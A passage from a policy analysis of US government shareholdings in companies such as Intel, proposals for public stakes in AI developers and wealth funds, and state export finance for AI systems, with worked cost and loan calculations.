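Intel's share price rose more than sixfold in the ten months after the purchase. The government's stake was worth $36 billion by April 2026 and later peaked at $61 billion, then fell to about $41 billion in a sell-off. The shares fell 28.6% on 30 October after Intel forecast weaker sales because of a slowdown in personal computers. The Vanguard USA's *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion* (2026) puts the stake at $28.5 billion after that fall, more than three times what the government agreed to pay.

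These figures count all 433.3 million shares, including those in escrow. Kasanmascheff reports that Intel released about 24 million escrowed shares in the nine months to 26 September 2026. Up to 135 million remained in escrow, worth almost $9 billion at the 30 October price. Nearly a third of the reported value thus depends on future work by Intel that the government has not yet paid for.

Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, doubts that taxpayers have gained anything. Lincicome (2026), in *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, argues that the government makes a profit only if it sells, and that it probably won't because private investors would then sell too. He cites a Cato estimate that Intel would have been worth $268 billion less in August 2026 if its shares had kept pace with the chip industry. Lincicome accepts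 that Tan's management explains some of the difference but thinks political support explains a good deal.

His first point seems too strong. Judging by Intel's trading volume on 30 October, investors normally trade about 108 million shares a day, so the whole stake equals roughly four days of trading. Selling gradually over a year or two would probably lower the price somewhat without destroying it. The political premium is a greater problem, because a sale could remove the expectation of government help that had raised the price.

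### The legal basis

The CHIPS Act neither authorises nor prohibits government share purchases. It allows the Commerce Department to provide "financial assistance" and to sign contracts on terms the department considers appropriate. According to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, reading this to include buying equity is expansive but plausible. In 2022, Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed an amendment that would have required grant recipients to give the government shares or warrants, but the Senate did not adopt it. The Biden administration instead asked large recipients for a share of any unexpectedly high returns. If the grants had required companies to take on the government as a shareholder, most chipmakers would probably have refused them and kept building in Asia.

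Few people can challenge the deals in court. When President Truman seized steel mills in 1952, the owners sued and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Intel, by contrast, agreed to its deal, at least formally, and Paisner is suing its directors rather than the government. Intel still warned investors that Congress, a court or a later administration could decide that the deal was unauthorised or void.

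One agency, the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), has clear authority to buy shares. Congress created it in 2018 to support projects abroad and let it buy minority stakes in companies. Elsewhere, the administration is relying on broad wording in laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee moved to write the Pentagon's share purchases into law (DeHaven, 2026, *Senate NDAA Would Give the Pentagon an Equity Portfolio*). Lincicome takes this as a sign that the administration has been acting without proper authority.

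### Counting the whole portfolio

There is no official list of the government's shareholdings, so most reports rely on two think tanks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* counted 30 deals worth $26.7 billion by July 2026, with Intel accounting for a third of the money. A later report by The National gave a total of 39 deals worth $27.7 billion, and a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Mint gave 43 deals worth about $30 billion.

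The Cato Institute counted 30 deals when the Council counted 39. Most of the gap is probably due to Cato leaving out the DFC, to which the Council had attributed six deals in July. Cato focuses on what is new about the administration's behaviour, and Congress had authorised the DFC to buy shares years before Trump's second term. The Council tracks everything Washington owns or plans to own, so it includes deals as soon as the government announces them. It also counts "quasi-equity", such as warrants.

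By December 2026, Cato's count had risen to 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The Council's figure of 43 from earlier in the year counts deals, so the two are not directly comparable.

The government may never acquire some of these stakes. It has announced investments in nine quantum-computing companies, for example, but most had not closed when the *Journal* counted them. In July 2026, the Commerce Department signed letters of intent, which are preliminary agreements, to give seven chip companies $874 million. *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) praises this funding for avoiding permanent state ownership, whereas The National lists several of the same companies among the government's holdings. Both descriptions could be accurate if the government takes small stakes and sells them later.

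Only part of the portfolio is closely related to AI. At least 16 deals are in metals, minerals and other natural resources, and 14 are in semiconductors. GlobalFoundries, the chipmaker that Abu Dhabi's Mubadala controls, could receive up to $300 million to develop optical links that move data between AI processors. The US government would get about 2% of the company, compared with Mubadala's 73%.

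The U.S. government keeps poor records of its corporate stakes. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, found holdings spread across at least four agencies, with no single ledger covering them all. Federal budget rules treat a share purchase as money spent and barely recognise any later gain, so no budget document shows the rise in the value of the Intel stake. Stakes in private companies, such as the magnet maker Vulcan Elements, are even harder to value because these companies do not file public accounts with the market regulator.

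The government has managed such a portfolio more carefully before. During the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which the government used to take shares in banks and the carmaker GM. Congress also set up a special inspector general and an oversight panel, and gave the programme an end date. Even so, the inspector general complained in 2009 that taxpayers were not learning what recipients did with the money.

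### Plans for public shares in AI developers

The more ambitious proposals concern companies that build AI models, rather than chipmakers such as Intel. They usually involve a public wealth fund, a state fund that would hold shares in AI companies on citizens' behalf. OpenAI proposed one in a policy paper in April 2026.

Senator Sanders proposed a much larger version in June. His bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would give the government a 50% stake in the country's largest AI companies. According to Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, the companies would pay a levy in shares instead of cash. Sanders argues that AI developers built their products from what writers, artists and other people have created, so the public should share the wealth. He also told his followers that the stake would let the public block harmful decisions by "oligarchs",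 according to The Daily Signal's *America, the Hedge Fund* (2026).

Trump has expressed a similar interest in sharing AI wealth. He said in June that he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". By July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of its shares (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). The reported idea was for other leading developers to give the same proportion.

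The proposal for a government stake in Nvidia is vaguer. Semafor reported on 1 December 2026 that Trump had privately raised the idea, and senior White House officials said his remarks "should be taken seriously". He had already told CNBC that he would have "loved" a stake but worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading. The administration had not raised the idea with Nvidia, and Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* found no details of the stake's size, structure or timing.

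| Company | Possible government share | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% | Agreed and closed, with some shares still in escrow |
| GlobalFoundries | About 2% | Letter of intent |
| OpenAI | 5% | Reported discussions |
| Other leading AI developers | 5% each | Reported idea |
| Largest US AI companies | 50% each | Bill proposed by Sanders |
| Nvidia | None stated | Trump has mentioned it, but not to Nvidia |

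The Intel method would not work for Nvidia because, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, the government has given Nvidia no comparable grants to convert into shares. Nvidia is worth well over $1 trillion, so buying 10% would cost more than $100 billion, which exceeds the CHIPS Act's $59 billion budget. Congress would have to provide the money, or Nvidia would have to give up the shares in return for something else.

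Economists on the left and right object that the United States, which runs a deficit, would have to borrow to finance a wealth fund. This is a good argument against buying shares, but it does not apply if companies donate them. Zuckerman suspects that the companies would expect something in return, and suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own lack of profits.

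### What a 5% stake would pay

At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, a 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of roughly 341 million US residents. If a fund held that stake and paid out 4% of its value each year, each resident would receive about $5 a year.

The table repeats the calculation for Anthropic's $965 billion valuation of May 2026 and for investors' late-October estimate of $1.5 trillion. It also includes OpenAI at $1 trillion, which Zuckerman thinks it could exceed when it lists its shares.

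| Company and valuation | Value of 5% | Per US resident | Yearly payment at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5.00 |
| Anthropic, $965 billion | $48.3 billion | $141 | $5.66 |
| OpenAI, $1 trillion | $50 billion | $147 | $5.87 |
| Anthropic, $1.5 trillion | $75 billion | $220 | $8.80 |

Stakes of 5% in both companies would pay less than $15 per person a year, even at the highest valuations in the table. The Intel stake is worth $28.5 billion, or about $84 per resident. That is two-thirds of the value of a 5% stake in OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation.

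Sanders's proposal would raise far more. With OpenAI valued at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion, half of both companies would be worth about $909 billion, or $2,660 a person, and a 4% payout would come to around $107 a person each year. That assumes the levy wouldn't lower the valuations. Each company would give the state its half by issuing as many new shares as it already has, free of charge, which would halve every existing owner's stake. Investors who feared a second levy would pay less for the shares or refuse to fund the next round, and both companies still need to raise a lot of money. A 5% levy would reduce existing owners' stakes by a twentieth, which is probably small enough for a company to offer voluntarily.

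### The comparison with Alaska

The Alaska Permanent Fund is the best-known American fund that pays citizens a dividend. In 1976, Alaskan voters amended the state constitution to save at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar mineral income. The fund invests the money in shares, bonds and property, and residents have received a yearly dividend since 1982, including $1,000 in 2025.

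A national fund would need about $8.5 trillion to pay every US resident $1,000 a year at a 4% payout. If the fund held 5% of each company it invested in, those companies would have to be worth $170 trillion in total. Alaska could afford its dividend because it had a lot of oil and fewer than a million people.

Alaska also owned the oil. Companies that took it from state land had to pay a royalty based on the oil's value, so the state received money even when the companies made no profit. The federal government does not own OpenAI's chips or weights. Sanders tries to establish a similar claim by arguing that the public supplied the raw material, but this claim is weaker than Alaska's. Training does not use up books and web pages, and most of them belong to authors and publishers around the world rather than to the US government.

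Shareholders receive money only after a company has paid its costs and decided to distribute what remains. Zuckerman notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to make a profit. If they paid no dividends, a fund that promised 4% a year would have to sell 4% of its shares every year. If the share price stayed the same, a yearly payment of $5 would shrink to about $3.30 after ten years.

Competition makes the income even less certain. Prices for a given level of ability fall steeply every year, and open-weight models are only months behind, so OpenAI has to stay ahead to keep charging high prices.

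Alaska's fund invests its oil income in other assets, which makes it safer than a federal fund would be if it kept only AI shares. The federal fund would have the least money to distribute in years when AI companies did badly. It could follow Alaska more closely by gradually selling its AI shares and buying shares in other industries.

The government could also charge for things it owns, such as federal land for data centres or public records for training. These charges would be much closer to an oil royalty than a gift of shares would be, because the payments would not depend on any one company's profits. They would probably raise less money, though, since developers can use private land and other data.

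### Britain's fund and the EU's proposal

The UK Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million, less than a tenth of what the US government agreed to pay for Intel shares. It invests in start-ups on market terms, usually £1 million to £10 million at a time, though it advertises a maximum of £20 million. It could back 50 companies at £10 million each.

It also offers each start-up up to a million GPU-hours on Britain's public supercomputers, enough to run about 114 chips for a year. That is just over 2% of the chips in Isambard-AI, so fifty companies using their full allowance would need slightly more than the whole machine for a year. The offer is useful to a young company that cannot get a long contract from a cloud provider, but it is far too small for training a leading model.

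In November 2026, the fund invested in Fractile, which designs AI chips in London and Bristol, alongside the state-owned British Business Bank and private investors. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) puts the round at more than £500 million and the company's value at over £5 billion. At that valuation, £10 million would buy only 0.2% of Fractile. The size of the stake may not matter if the aim is to help British companies get started, but such a small shareholder has almost no power to stop them moving abroad or selling to an American buyer unless its contract gives it a special right to object.

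The European Commission has proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which would hold shares in technology companies on behalf of the European Union. The EU would have the same problem as Britain if it spread its money thinly. It would also have a conflict of interest, because the Commission enforces the EU's rules for developers of large AI models and would have to regulate both the companies it invested in and their American competitors. Britain's fund mostly avoids this conflict by backing small companies.

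### The state as owner and regulator

Supporters of public shareholding think that taxpayers who take a risk on a company should benefit if it succeeds, which shares allow and grants do not. Shares also let the state support an industry it considers essential without running it. In Intel's case, the government has promised not to interfere in most board decisions. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* describes federal share purchases as part of a policy for industries that matter to national security.

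The U.S. government has previously owned shares in companies it regulated. In the mid-1930s, a federal agency held stakes in about half the country's banks. Since the 1950s, however, the government has usually taken shares only during a crisis and sold them afterward.

Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, told CBS News that a government with shares is like a referee who has a stake in one of the teams. The government can help its own company through regulation, contracts or tariffs, and a competitor without a government shareholder has no equivalent protection. Sandler writes in *State Capitalism in America* that some agencies have openly promised to use state power to raise the value of their investments. Lincicome adds that investors may see a company without state backing as riskier and charge it more for capital, even if the government never acts against it.

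Intel provides some evidence for this concern. When Apple's chief executive visited the White House in August 2025 to ask for a tariff exemption, Trump and the commerce secretary reportedly pressed him to use Intel's factories. Apple received the exemption, and Trump announced a deal between the two companies ten months later. Lincicome says the deal was still unconfirmed in August 2026, so the case does not prove that the state forced Apple to become a customer. It does show why a passive shareholding offers little protection. Intel's agreement restricts how the Commerce Department votes but not how the rest of the government treats Intel's customers and competitors.

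Officials' personal interests make the conflict worse. According to Roytburg, ethics filings show that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets. Trump also owns Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars, so a government purchase that raised their price would benefit him.

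A small stake in an AI developer would probably add less to the government's financial interest than critics suggest. If a safety rule reduced OpenAI's value from $852 billion by 10%, a fund with 5% would lose about $4.3 billion. Federal corporation tax already gives the government a larger claim on a profitable company, at 21% of taxable profits. If that claim does not make regulation impossible, adding a 5% stake should not either.

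The government taxes every profitable company, so taxes give it little reason to favour one over another, but a stake in OpenAI alone would give it a reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic. Owning 5% of each leading developer would mostly remove that bias, but the state would still gain by protecting them all from new companies and free open-weight models. At Sanders's 50%, every dollar of value that a regulation destroyed would cost the public fund 50 cents. However, owning half of a developer would also let the state insist on safety measures that other shareholders might resist.

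The government could reduce the conflict by placing its shares in a fund that has no role in regulation, grants or contracts. The fund could publish its holdings and votes, as Norway's does. It could also sell its shares on a timetable, which is close to what Lincicome wants for the existing portfolio. A president could still pressure both the fund and the regulator. Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and DeHaven expects them to investigate the equity stakes in 2027.

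## How export loans and guarantees spread a country's AI technology abroad

The US government also uses public money to help foreigners buy American AI technology, usually through an export credit agency such as the Export-Import Bank (EXIM). In July 2025, President Trump ordered EXIM and other agencies to support exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to finished applications. By December 2026, the government had approved 33 groups of companies to sell such systems, but it does not appear to have announced a loan to any of their customers.

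### How an agency finances a foreign buyer

With a direct loan, the agency lends public money to the foreign buyer, who uses it to pay the exporter and repays the agency over several years. With a guarantee, a private bank makes the loan and the agency promises to repay the bank if the buyer doesn't. The bank faces little risk and can charge less interest, although the agency usually takes a fee for its promise. Export credit insurance covers an exporter whose customer pays late or never, and political risk insurance covers an investor against events such as a foreign government seizing a data centre. An agency can also buy shares in the foreign project, and then earns money only if the project does.

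Unlike EXIM, the Development Finance Corporation (DFC) can buy shares and does not require the private projects it backs, mostly in poorer countries, to buy American goods.

Cheap credit works like a discount on the equipment. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion to buy AI servers, repays $100 million a year for ten years, and pays 5% interest where its bank would charge 7%. Each year it saves 2% of what it still owes, which is $20 million in the first year, $18 million in the second and $2 million in the tenth. The savings total $110 million, but money saved later is worth less, so at a 7% discount rate they are worth about $85 million today. For any loan L at s points below a market rate r, the benefit is (s/r)(L − P), where P is today's value of the principal repayments, here $702 million.

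That equals a discount of 8.5% on the servers. If chips keep improving at the average rate Epoch AI reports, 49% a year, the buyer could gain as much by waiting less than three months. Cheap credit is therefore a weak reason for a rich buyer to choose one country's technology. It matters much more to a buyer that can't get a bank loan on reasonable terms.

The cost to taxpayers depends mainly on whether the buyer repays. If the US Treasury borrows at 4% and the buyer repays in full and on time at 5%, the government profits even though the buyer got a below-market rate. But the bank wanted 7% partly because some borrowers default, and the agency has taken over that risk. A default in the third year could cost taxpayers several hundred million dollars.

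### Reasons to finance someone else's compute

The oldest reason for these loans and guarantees is to increase sales. EXIM exists to support American jobs through exports, and a foreign customer that can borrow cheaply may buy more. Officials also want other countries to keep depending on American technology and to adopt the rules and habits that come with it. The executive order's aim, as CyberScoop quotes it, is to have "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide. The US Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) also lists high-value American jobs as a goal.

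Export support can give a country influence over standards abroad. Applicants to the programme must explain which American cybersecurity standards, or comparable ones, their systems will meet. A health ministry that buys such a system trains its staff on those standards, and officials who later write national rules may start from what their staff already know.

China is the main competitor. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*, which relies on a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes the programme as an effort to win customers who might otherwise choose Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Washington wants to sell whole systems rather than parts because foreign governments, particularly in poorer countries, struggle to navigate the American technology industry's products, while Chinese companies offer a simple,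 ready-to-use package.

*Promoting the Stack*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests another reason for the government to support AI exports. American companies may neglect poorer countries because they offer little profit, while the government cares about those countries for diplomatic reasons. Selling a complete package also makes it more likely that buyers of American chips will run American models on them. But this conflicts somewhat with the administration's hope that allies will build on American technology, since a customer who buys everything from the chips to the applications has little left to build.

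### What counts as an American package

Executive Order 14320, which Trump signed on 23 July 2025, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the programme. Commerce launched it on 21 October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, and published the detailed rules the following April. Companies apply as a consortium, and the call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026) requires each one to cover five layers:

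1. hardware and infrastructure, including chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
2. systems for collecting, preparing and labelling data
3. AI models
4. security for the models and systems
5. applications for a particular purpose, such as health care, farming or defence

A consortium can apply without having a foreign buyer. Commerce calls it "pre-set" because it is a standing team, and officials can offer its package to any suitable customer. The customer does not have to buy every layer.

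The rules on domestic content apply to a package's hardware. The Commerce Department presumes that a package meets them if at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States, counting American parts, assembly and related services. That may be difficult for packages built around Nvidia's best chips, since TSMC has made most of them in Taiwan. A consortium that misses the threshold can still qualify if the commerce secretary decides that its package serves the national interest.

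The ownership rules are stricter. The lead company, or "anchor member", and its ultimate parent must be American. Americans must own and control at least 51% of the company that owns the AI model, so the small stakes that Abu Dhabi's MGX holds in OpenAI and Anthropic would not break the rule. An open-weight model can come from elsewhere if a qualifying American-owned company adapts, secures and supports it, so a consortium could use a European one. Commerce excludes models from companies in "countries of concern", which include China, so Kimi and GLM would not qualify. It also bars members, subcontractors and local partners from those countries.

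In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply most of the hardware or the AI model, but only in a package for its own country. Commerce calls such a company a "National Champion Enterprise", whereas the *Journal* used "national champions" for American companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft that would take part in the programme. The exception lets a government buy American technology without abandoning its own AI company, which may make the package easier to accept in a country like South Korea that has invested heavily in local models.

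Designation can bring diplomatic help, priority in export licensing and referrals to federal lenders, but it does not ensure any of them. EXIM still judges whether a buyer can repay, and licensing officials can still refuse a chip licence.

### Designations and deals

Commerce accepted proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026 and received 78, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). It had intended to decide on each within about 80 days of receiving it, or by mid-September for the last, but it announced the first 33 designations on 16 November. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* counts 19 different lead companies among them, because several lead more than one group, and notes that selection is not an export contract.

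An executive order of 29 September 2026 introduced the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, for what the federal government had called artificial intelligence. The American AI Exports Program became the American SI Exports Program, and the Commerce Department's National AI Center became the National SI Center. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on chip licences, refers to "SI semiconductors". Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people at almost everything, but the federal term refers to the same technology as before and does not imply that the products are that capable.

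Salesforce, an American software company, leads one of the 33 consortia. Its package runs on Salesforce's own cloud system and combines data management with AI agents that use models from Salesforce or other companies, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). A government that bought the package would get useful software but would not necessarily own any chips. Exports of American AI therefore do not always add to the customer's national compute, and may only increase the number of people who rent American compute.

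Commerce was due to open a second route on 30 November for "on-demand" consortia, which form for a particular sale and need to supply only the layers the customer wants. This route should suit lenders better because an agency can assess one buyer and one project.

A project in El Salvador shows how early the lending still is. The government wants to build and own data centres that use Dell and Nvidia technology and run on geothermal power and solar panels made in Ohio. The US agencies EXIM and DFC have discussed financing them. Revista EyN's *EE.UU. considera financiar centros de datos en El Salvador* reports, however, that an EXIM spokesman said the agency had neither approved nor committed any money, and a DFC official said DFC had not agreed to take part. The article adds that El Salvador hopes to start construction in the first half of 2027. Nobody has published a budget. Trump said recently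 that he wants to discourage American companies from building data centres abroad, which is hard to reconcile with lending for them.

### EXIM's rules for AI exports

EXIM (2026) announced an initiative called ExportAI on 21 May and has since renamed it ExportSI. The initiative offers insurance and guarantees for medium-term deals, and direct loans and guarantees for long-term ones. Exporters can make a simple statement about where their products come from instead of going through detailed certification.

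The most valuable change is that EXIM now counts some foreign content when it sets its support for products that Commerce has designated. It usually bases support on the American share of an export, so a server full of Taiwanese chips gets a smaller loan than one made entirely in Texas. In EXIM's illustration, the change adds more than $80 million, or roughly a third, to its support. The extra lending makes the package easier to sell, but much of it pays for work done outside the United States, which weakens the argument that such loans create American jobs.

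In 2025, IAPS put EXIM's loans and other commitments at $34.1 billion, well below the legal limit of $135 billion. Project Vault has since used up to $10 billion of that gap. Even if EXIM spent all of the remaining $90 billion or so on AI, it would match about six weeks of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. IAPS concluded that EXIM's financing would not greatly increase the funds available to American companies, though it might persuade some of them to sell in places they would otherwise ignore.

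The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* reports that Congress might raise EXIM's limit to $205 billion. This may confuse EXIM with DFC, whose limit Congress raised from $60 billion to $205 billion in December 2025. DFC therefore has much more room under its limit than the $11 billion IAPS estimated it had left earlier that year. EXIM's authority to make new loans expires on 31 December 2026 unless Congress renews it (Fitzgerald, *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline*, 2026).

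The financing EXIM has approved so far has more to do with the AI industry at home. BIC Magazine's *$547 million financing backs new industrial cable plant in Waller, Texas* describes one example, a $547 million guarantee for a Polish company's cable factory in Texas. The cables will carry power in data centres, mines and factories. The guarantee may help Americans build compute, but it doesn't finance compute in other countries.

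### Lending against chips that age

A lender normally wants security, meaning something it can take and sell if the borrower stops paying. Aircraft are good security because they fly for decades and many airlines want them. AI chips are much worse security for a long loan.

Suppose a company buys $1.18 billion of chips, pays 15% in cash and borrows the remaining $1 billion. The table compares its debt with the cost of new chips that deliver the same performance, assuming performance per dollar improves by 49% a year.

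| End of year | Replacement value of the chips | Still owed on a ten-year loan | Still owed on a five-year loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $790 million | $900 million | $800 million |
| 2 | $530 million | $800 million | $600 million |
| 3 | $360 million | $700 million | $400 million |
| 4 | $240 million | $600 million | $200 million |
| 5 | $160 million | $500 million | Nothing |

With the ten-year loan, the debt exceeds the chips' value from the first year on, and the gap reaches $360 million in the fourth year. With the five-year loan, the gap never exceeds about $70 million, so a slightly larger cash payment would remove it. The shorter loan is much safer for the lender, but at two percentage points below the market rate, it saves the buyer about $51 million, compared with $85 million for the ten-year loan.

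The real gap could be smaller, because used chips hold their price when new ones are scarce, and a data centre's building and power connection keep their value for much longer than the chips do. It could also be larger, because a lender that repossesses thousands of chips in a foreign country has to find a buyer there or ship them out, and in some countries it might need an American licence to do so.

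Lenders rely on the borrower's income, rather than on the chips, for repayment. Chuang and Liu report in *Banks chase risky chip loans* that banks recently played key roles in about $3.8 billion of loans for AI chips to three companies in Asia, including $3.1 billion for Zankore, a data-centre company in Indonesia. Banks are likely to ask such borrowers to show that they will earn enough to repay and to keep larger cash reserves for the payments. Eric Tan, a lawyer who works on these deals, named rapid depreciation, obsolete technology and volatile rents as the lenders' main risks.

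A state agency can ask the buyer's government for a promise to repay, which a private bank often can't get. This protects the lender but leaves the buyer's taxpayers with the risk that the chips become outdated before the loan is repaid. If El Salvador borrowed for ten years to buy chips that it used for five, its government would spend the last five years paying for machines it had already replaced, and would have to borrow again for the new ones. A sensible loan would set separate repayment periods, perhaps five years for the chips and fifteen for the power plant and buildings.

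### China, Japan and South Korea

Chinese state banks have the longest record of financing data centres abroad, though most of what they paid for came before the current demand for AI. In 2019, Kenya arranged about $170 million of Chinese finance for a data centre and "smart city" project at Konza, near Nairobi, with Huawei as the supplier. In 2021, Senegal opened a government data centre that cost around €70 million, equipped by Huawei and financed by a Chinese loan. In both cases the money paid for ordinary computing, such as storing government records. Chinese banks publish few of their loan contracts, so outsiders cannot say with confidence how much they have lent for AI chips.

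Kenya and Senegal also show that the amounts can be small. A state doesn't have to lend tens of billions of dollars to become the main supplier to a poor country's government. At Epoch AI's figure of $50,000 per chip for a complete cluster, $170 million would pay for about 3,400 Blackwell chips, more than enough to run a large model for a ministry.

Japan provides export finance mainly through the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, which lends, and Nippon Export and Investment Insurance. In its largest recent promise, part of a 2025 trade deal with Washington, Japan undertook to provide up to $550 billion in equity, loans and guarantees for projects in the United States. One of the first projects was a $33 billion gas-fired power complex in Ohio intended largely for data centres. Neither figure is an amount actually lent. Unlike most export finance, much of the money would strengthen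 America's compute rather than spread Japan's, although Japanese firms hope to supply equipment.

South Korea's announcements are at an earlier stage, since they are agreements to cooperate rather than loans. In September 2026, its export credit agency, Korea Eximbank, signed an agreement with the African Development Bank that covers AI, minerals and renewable energy and revises a 2005 pact, according to Lee's *Korea Eximbank taps Africa's AI, minerals, infrastructure markets* (2026). The following month, Korea Eximbank agreed to work more closely with the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies. The Korea Times' *Korea Eximbank, IFC seek to deepen cooperation in strategic industries* (2026) lists AI and digital infrastructure among the areas for joint finance.

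Judging by money actually lent, China is ahead in financing government data centres, and none of the four countries has demonstrated large-scale export lending for AI chips. Private banks have gone further than the agencies, lending $3.1 billion to a single Indonesian borrower.

### The OECD Arrangement

In the 1970s, governments competed for export orders by offering foreign buyers cheaper and longer loans. If every government does this, taxpayers pay more while each country's exporters win roughly the same orders as before. Since 1978, a group of mostly rich countries has limited this competition through the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits, which the OECD hosts.

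The participants in the OECD Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. They call it a gentlemen's agreement, so no court can enforce it between them, although the EU has written it into its own law. China does not take part. China and the United States began talks in 2012 on rules that would cover both, and the participants suspended them in 2020.

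The Arrangement covers official credit of two years or more for exports of goods and services. The buyer must normally pay at least 15% of the contract in advance. Since a 2023 reform, buyers in most sectors can have up to 15 years to repay. For a fixed-rate loan, the minimum interest rate is generally the yield on the relevant government's bonds plus one percentage point. The agency must also charge a minimum premium for the risk of default, which is higher for riskier countries.

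These limits still allow a generous loan. If the government's bonds yield 4%, its export credit agency can lend at 5%. The company whose bank wanted 7% could therefore get its two-point reduction within the rules, although the risk premium would offset some of the $85 million. The limit on repayment time is even looser, since it would allow a 15-year loan for chips, which would be a very bad loan.

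The OECD Arrangement on export credits has no special chapter for AI, as it does for nuclear plants and aircraft, so an EXIM loan for American servers falls under its general rules. Much of the support in a full-stack package falls outside the Arrangement because it is not export credit. This includes equity investments, diplomatic help, faster export licences, and DFC loans that do not depend on buying American goods. A cloud subscription paid monthly is also outside, because it involves no loan. A government that wanted to subsidise AI exports heavily could move its support into these forms without breaking its commitments to the other participants.

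Participants may also match better terms offered by a competitor, even one from outside the group. If China offered Kenya a loan at 2%, EXIM could in principle do the same. Matching discourages outsiders from undercutting the group, but it also lets one determined outsider lead all the participants to offer more generous terms. World Trade Organization rules, which do bind China, prohibit export subsidies but accept loans that follow the Arrangement's interest-rate rules. To bring a case, though, another government would need to know the terms of the loan.

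The OECD Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits limits how cheap each loan can be, but not how much a country can lend in total. The United States could lend $100 billion for AI exports on permitted terms, and Japan could lend the same amount.

### Reliance, wasted subsidy and new rivals

Equipment can create lasting dependence. In 2020, Congress set aside $1.9 billion to help small American telecoms companies replace equipment they had bought from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE because it was cheap. The bill turned out to be about $5 billion, and replacing the equipment was expensive even with the government's full support.

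AI chips probably make a customer less dependent on its supplier than a telephone network does, because the owner has to replace them every few years and can choose a new supplier each time. Software written for Nvidia's CUDA, staff who know one company's cloud, and applications that a ministry uses every day make switching harder. A package that includes applications is therefore more likely to create lasting reliance than a shipment of chips. But customers can buy the chips without the rest. A government could borrow from EXIM to buy Nvidia chips and run a free Chinese model on them, unless the loan contract prohibited it.

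It is harder to answer the complaint that such finance pays for sales that would have happened anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use the programme for diplomacy instead of approving deals that companies would pursue without it. IAPS made a similar point in 2025. The government had leverage over the UAE and Saudi Arabia because they needed licences for American chips, but a company that can already export freely has less reason to join a consortium.

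The subsidy cost of each additional dollar of exports depends on how many of the financed sales would not have happened otherwise. If $1 billion of lending carries a subsidy of $85 million and half of the sales it finances are new, each additional dollar of exports costs 17 cents. If only a tenth are new, it costs 85 cents. If Nvidia is selling every chip it can get, a subsidised sale to one country only takes chips away from another customer and creates no extra exports, though it could still be worthwhile for diplomatic reasons.

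There is some evidence that EXIM's loans create exports. Between 2015 and 2019, the agency could not approve large deals, first because its authority lapsed and then because its board had too few members. *EXIM's Exit*, by Kabir, Matray, Müller and Xu, compares companies that had depended on the agency with similar ones that hadn't, and finds that the dependent companies lost sales and cut investment and jobs. This is evidence against the claim that EXIM only helps companies that don't need it. The result may not apply to AI, since Microsoft can finance its own customers and Asian banks are already lending for chips. The loans are most likely to make a difference for small exporters and for buyers in countries that banks avoid.

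The concern that export credit strengthens foreign rivals has already come up in aviation. Delta Air Lines sued EXIM over guarantees that helped Air India buy Boeing aircraft, arguing that cheap credit was helping a foreign airline compete with Delta. An American cloud company could make the same complaint about a foreign data centre that gets its servers at an effective discount of 8.5%. But Boeing's workers gained from the sale, and Air India might otherwise have bought from Airbus.

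Governments worry that a buyer will use the chips for its army or share them with China. Lending gives only limited protection against that. The lending agency can write conditions into the contract, but once the buyer has the chips, the agency's main threat is to demand its money back. Conditions on later chip deliveries and software updates are stronger, and the loan adds little to them.

By these tests, El Salvador is a better candidate than the Gulf states or Singapore. It is unlikely to become a military or commercial rival, and private banks would probably charge it high interest, so an export loan could lead to a sale that would not otherwise happen. But it is the kind of borrower most likely to have trouble repaying.

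## How the United States limits what other countries can accumulate

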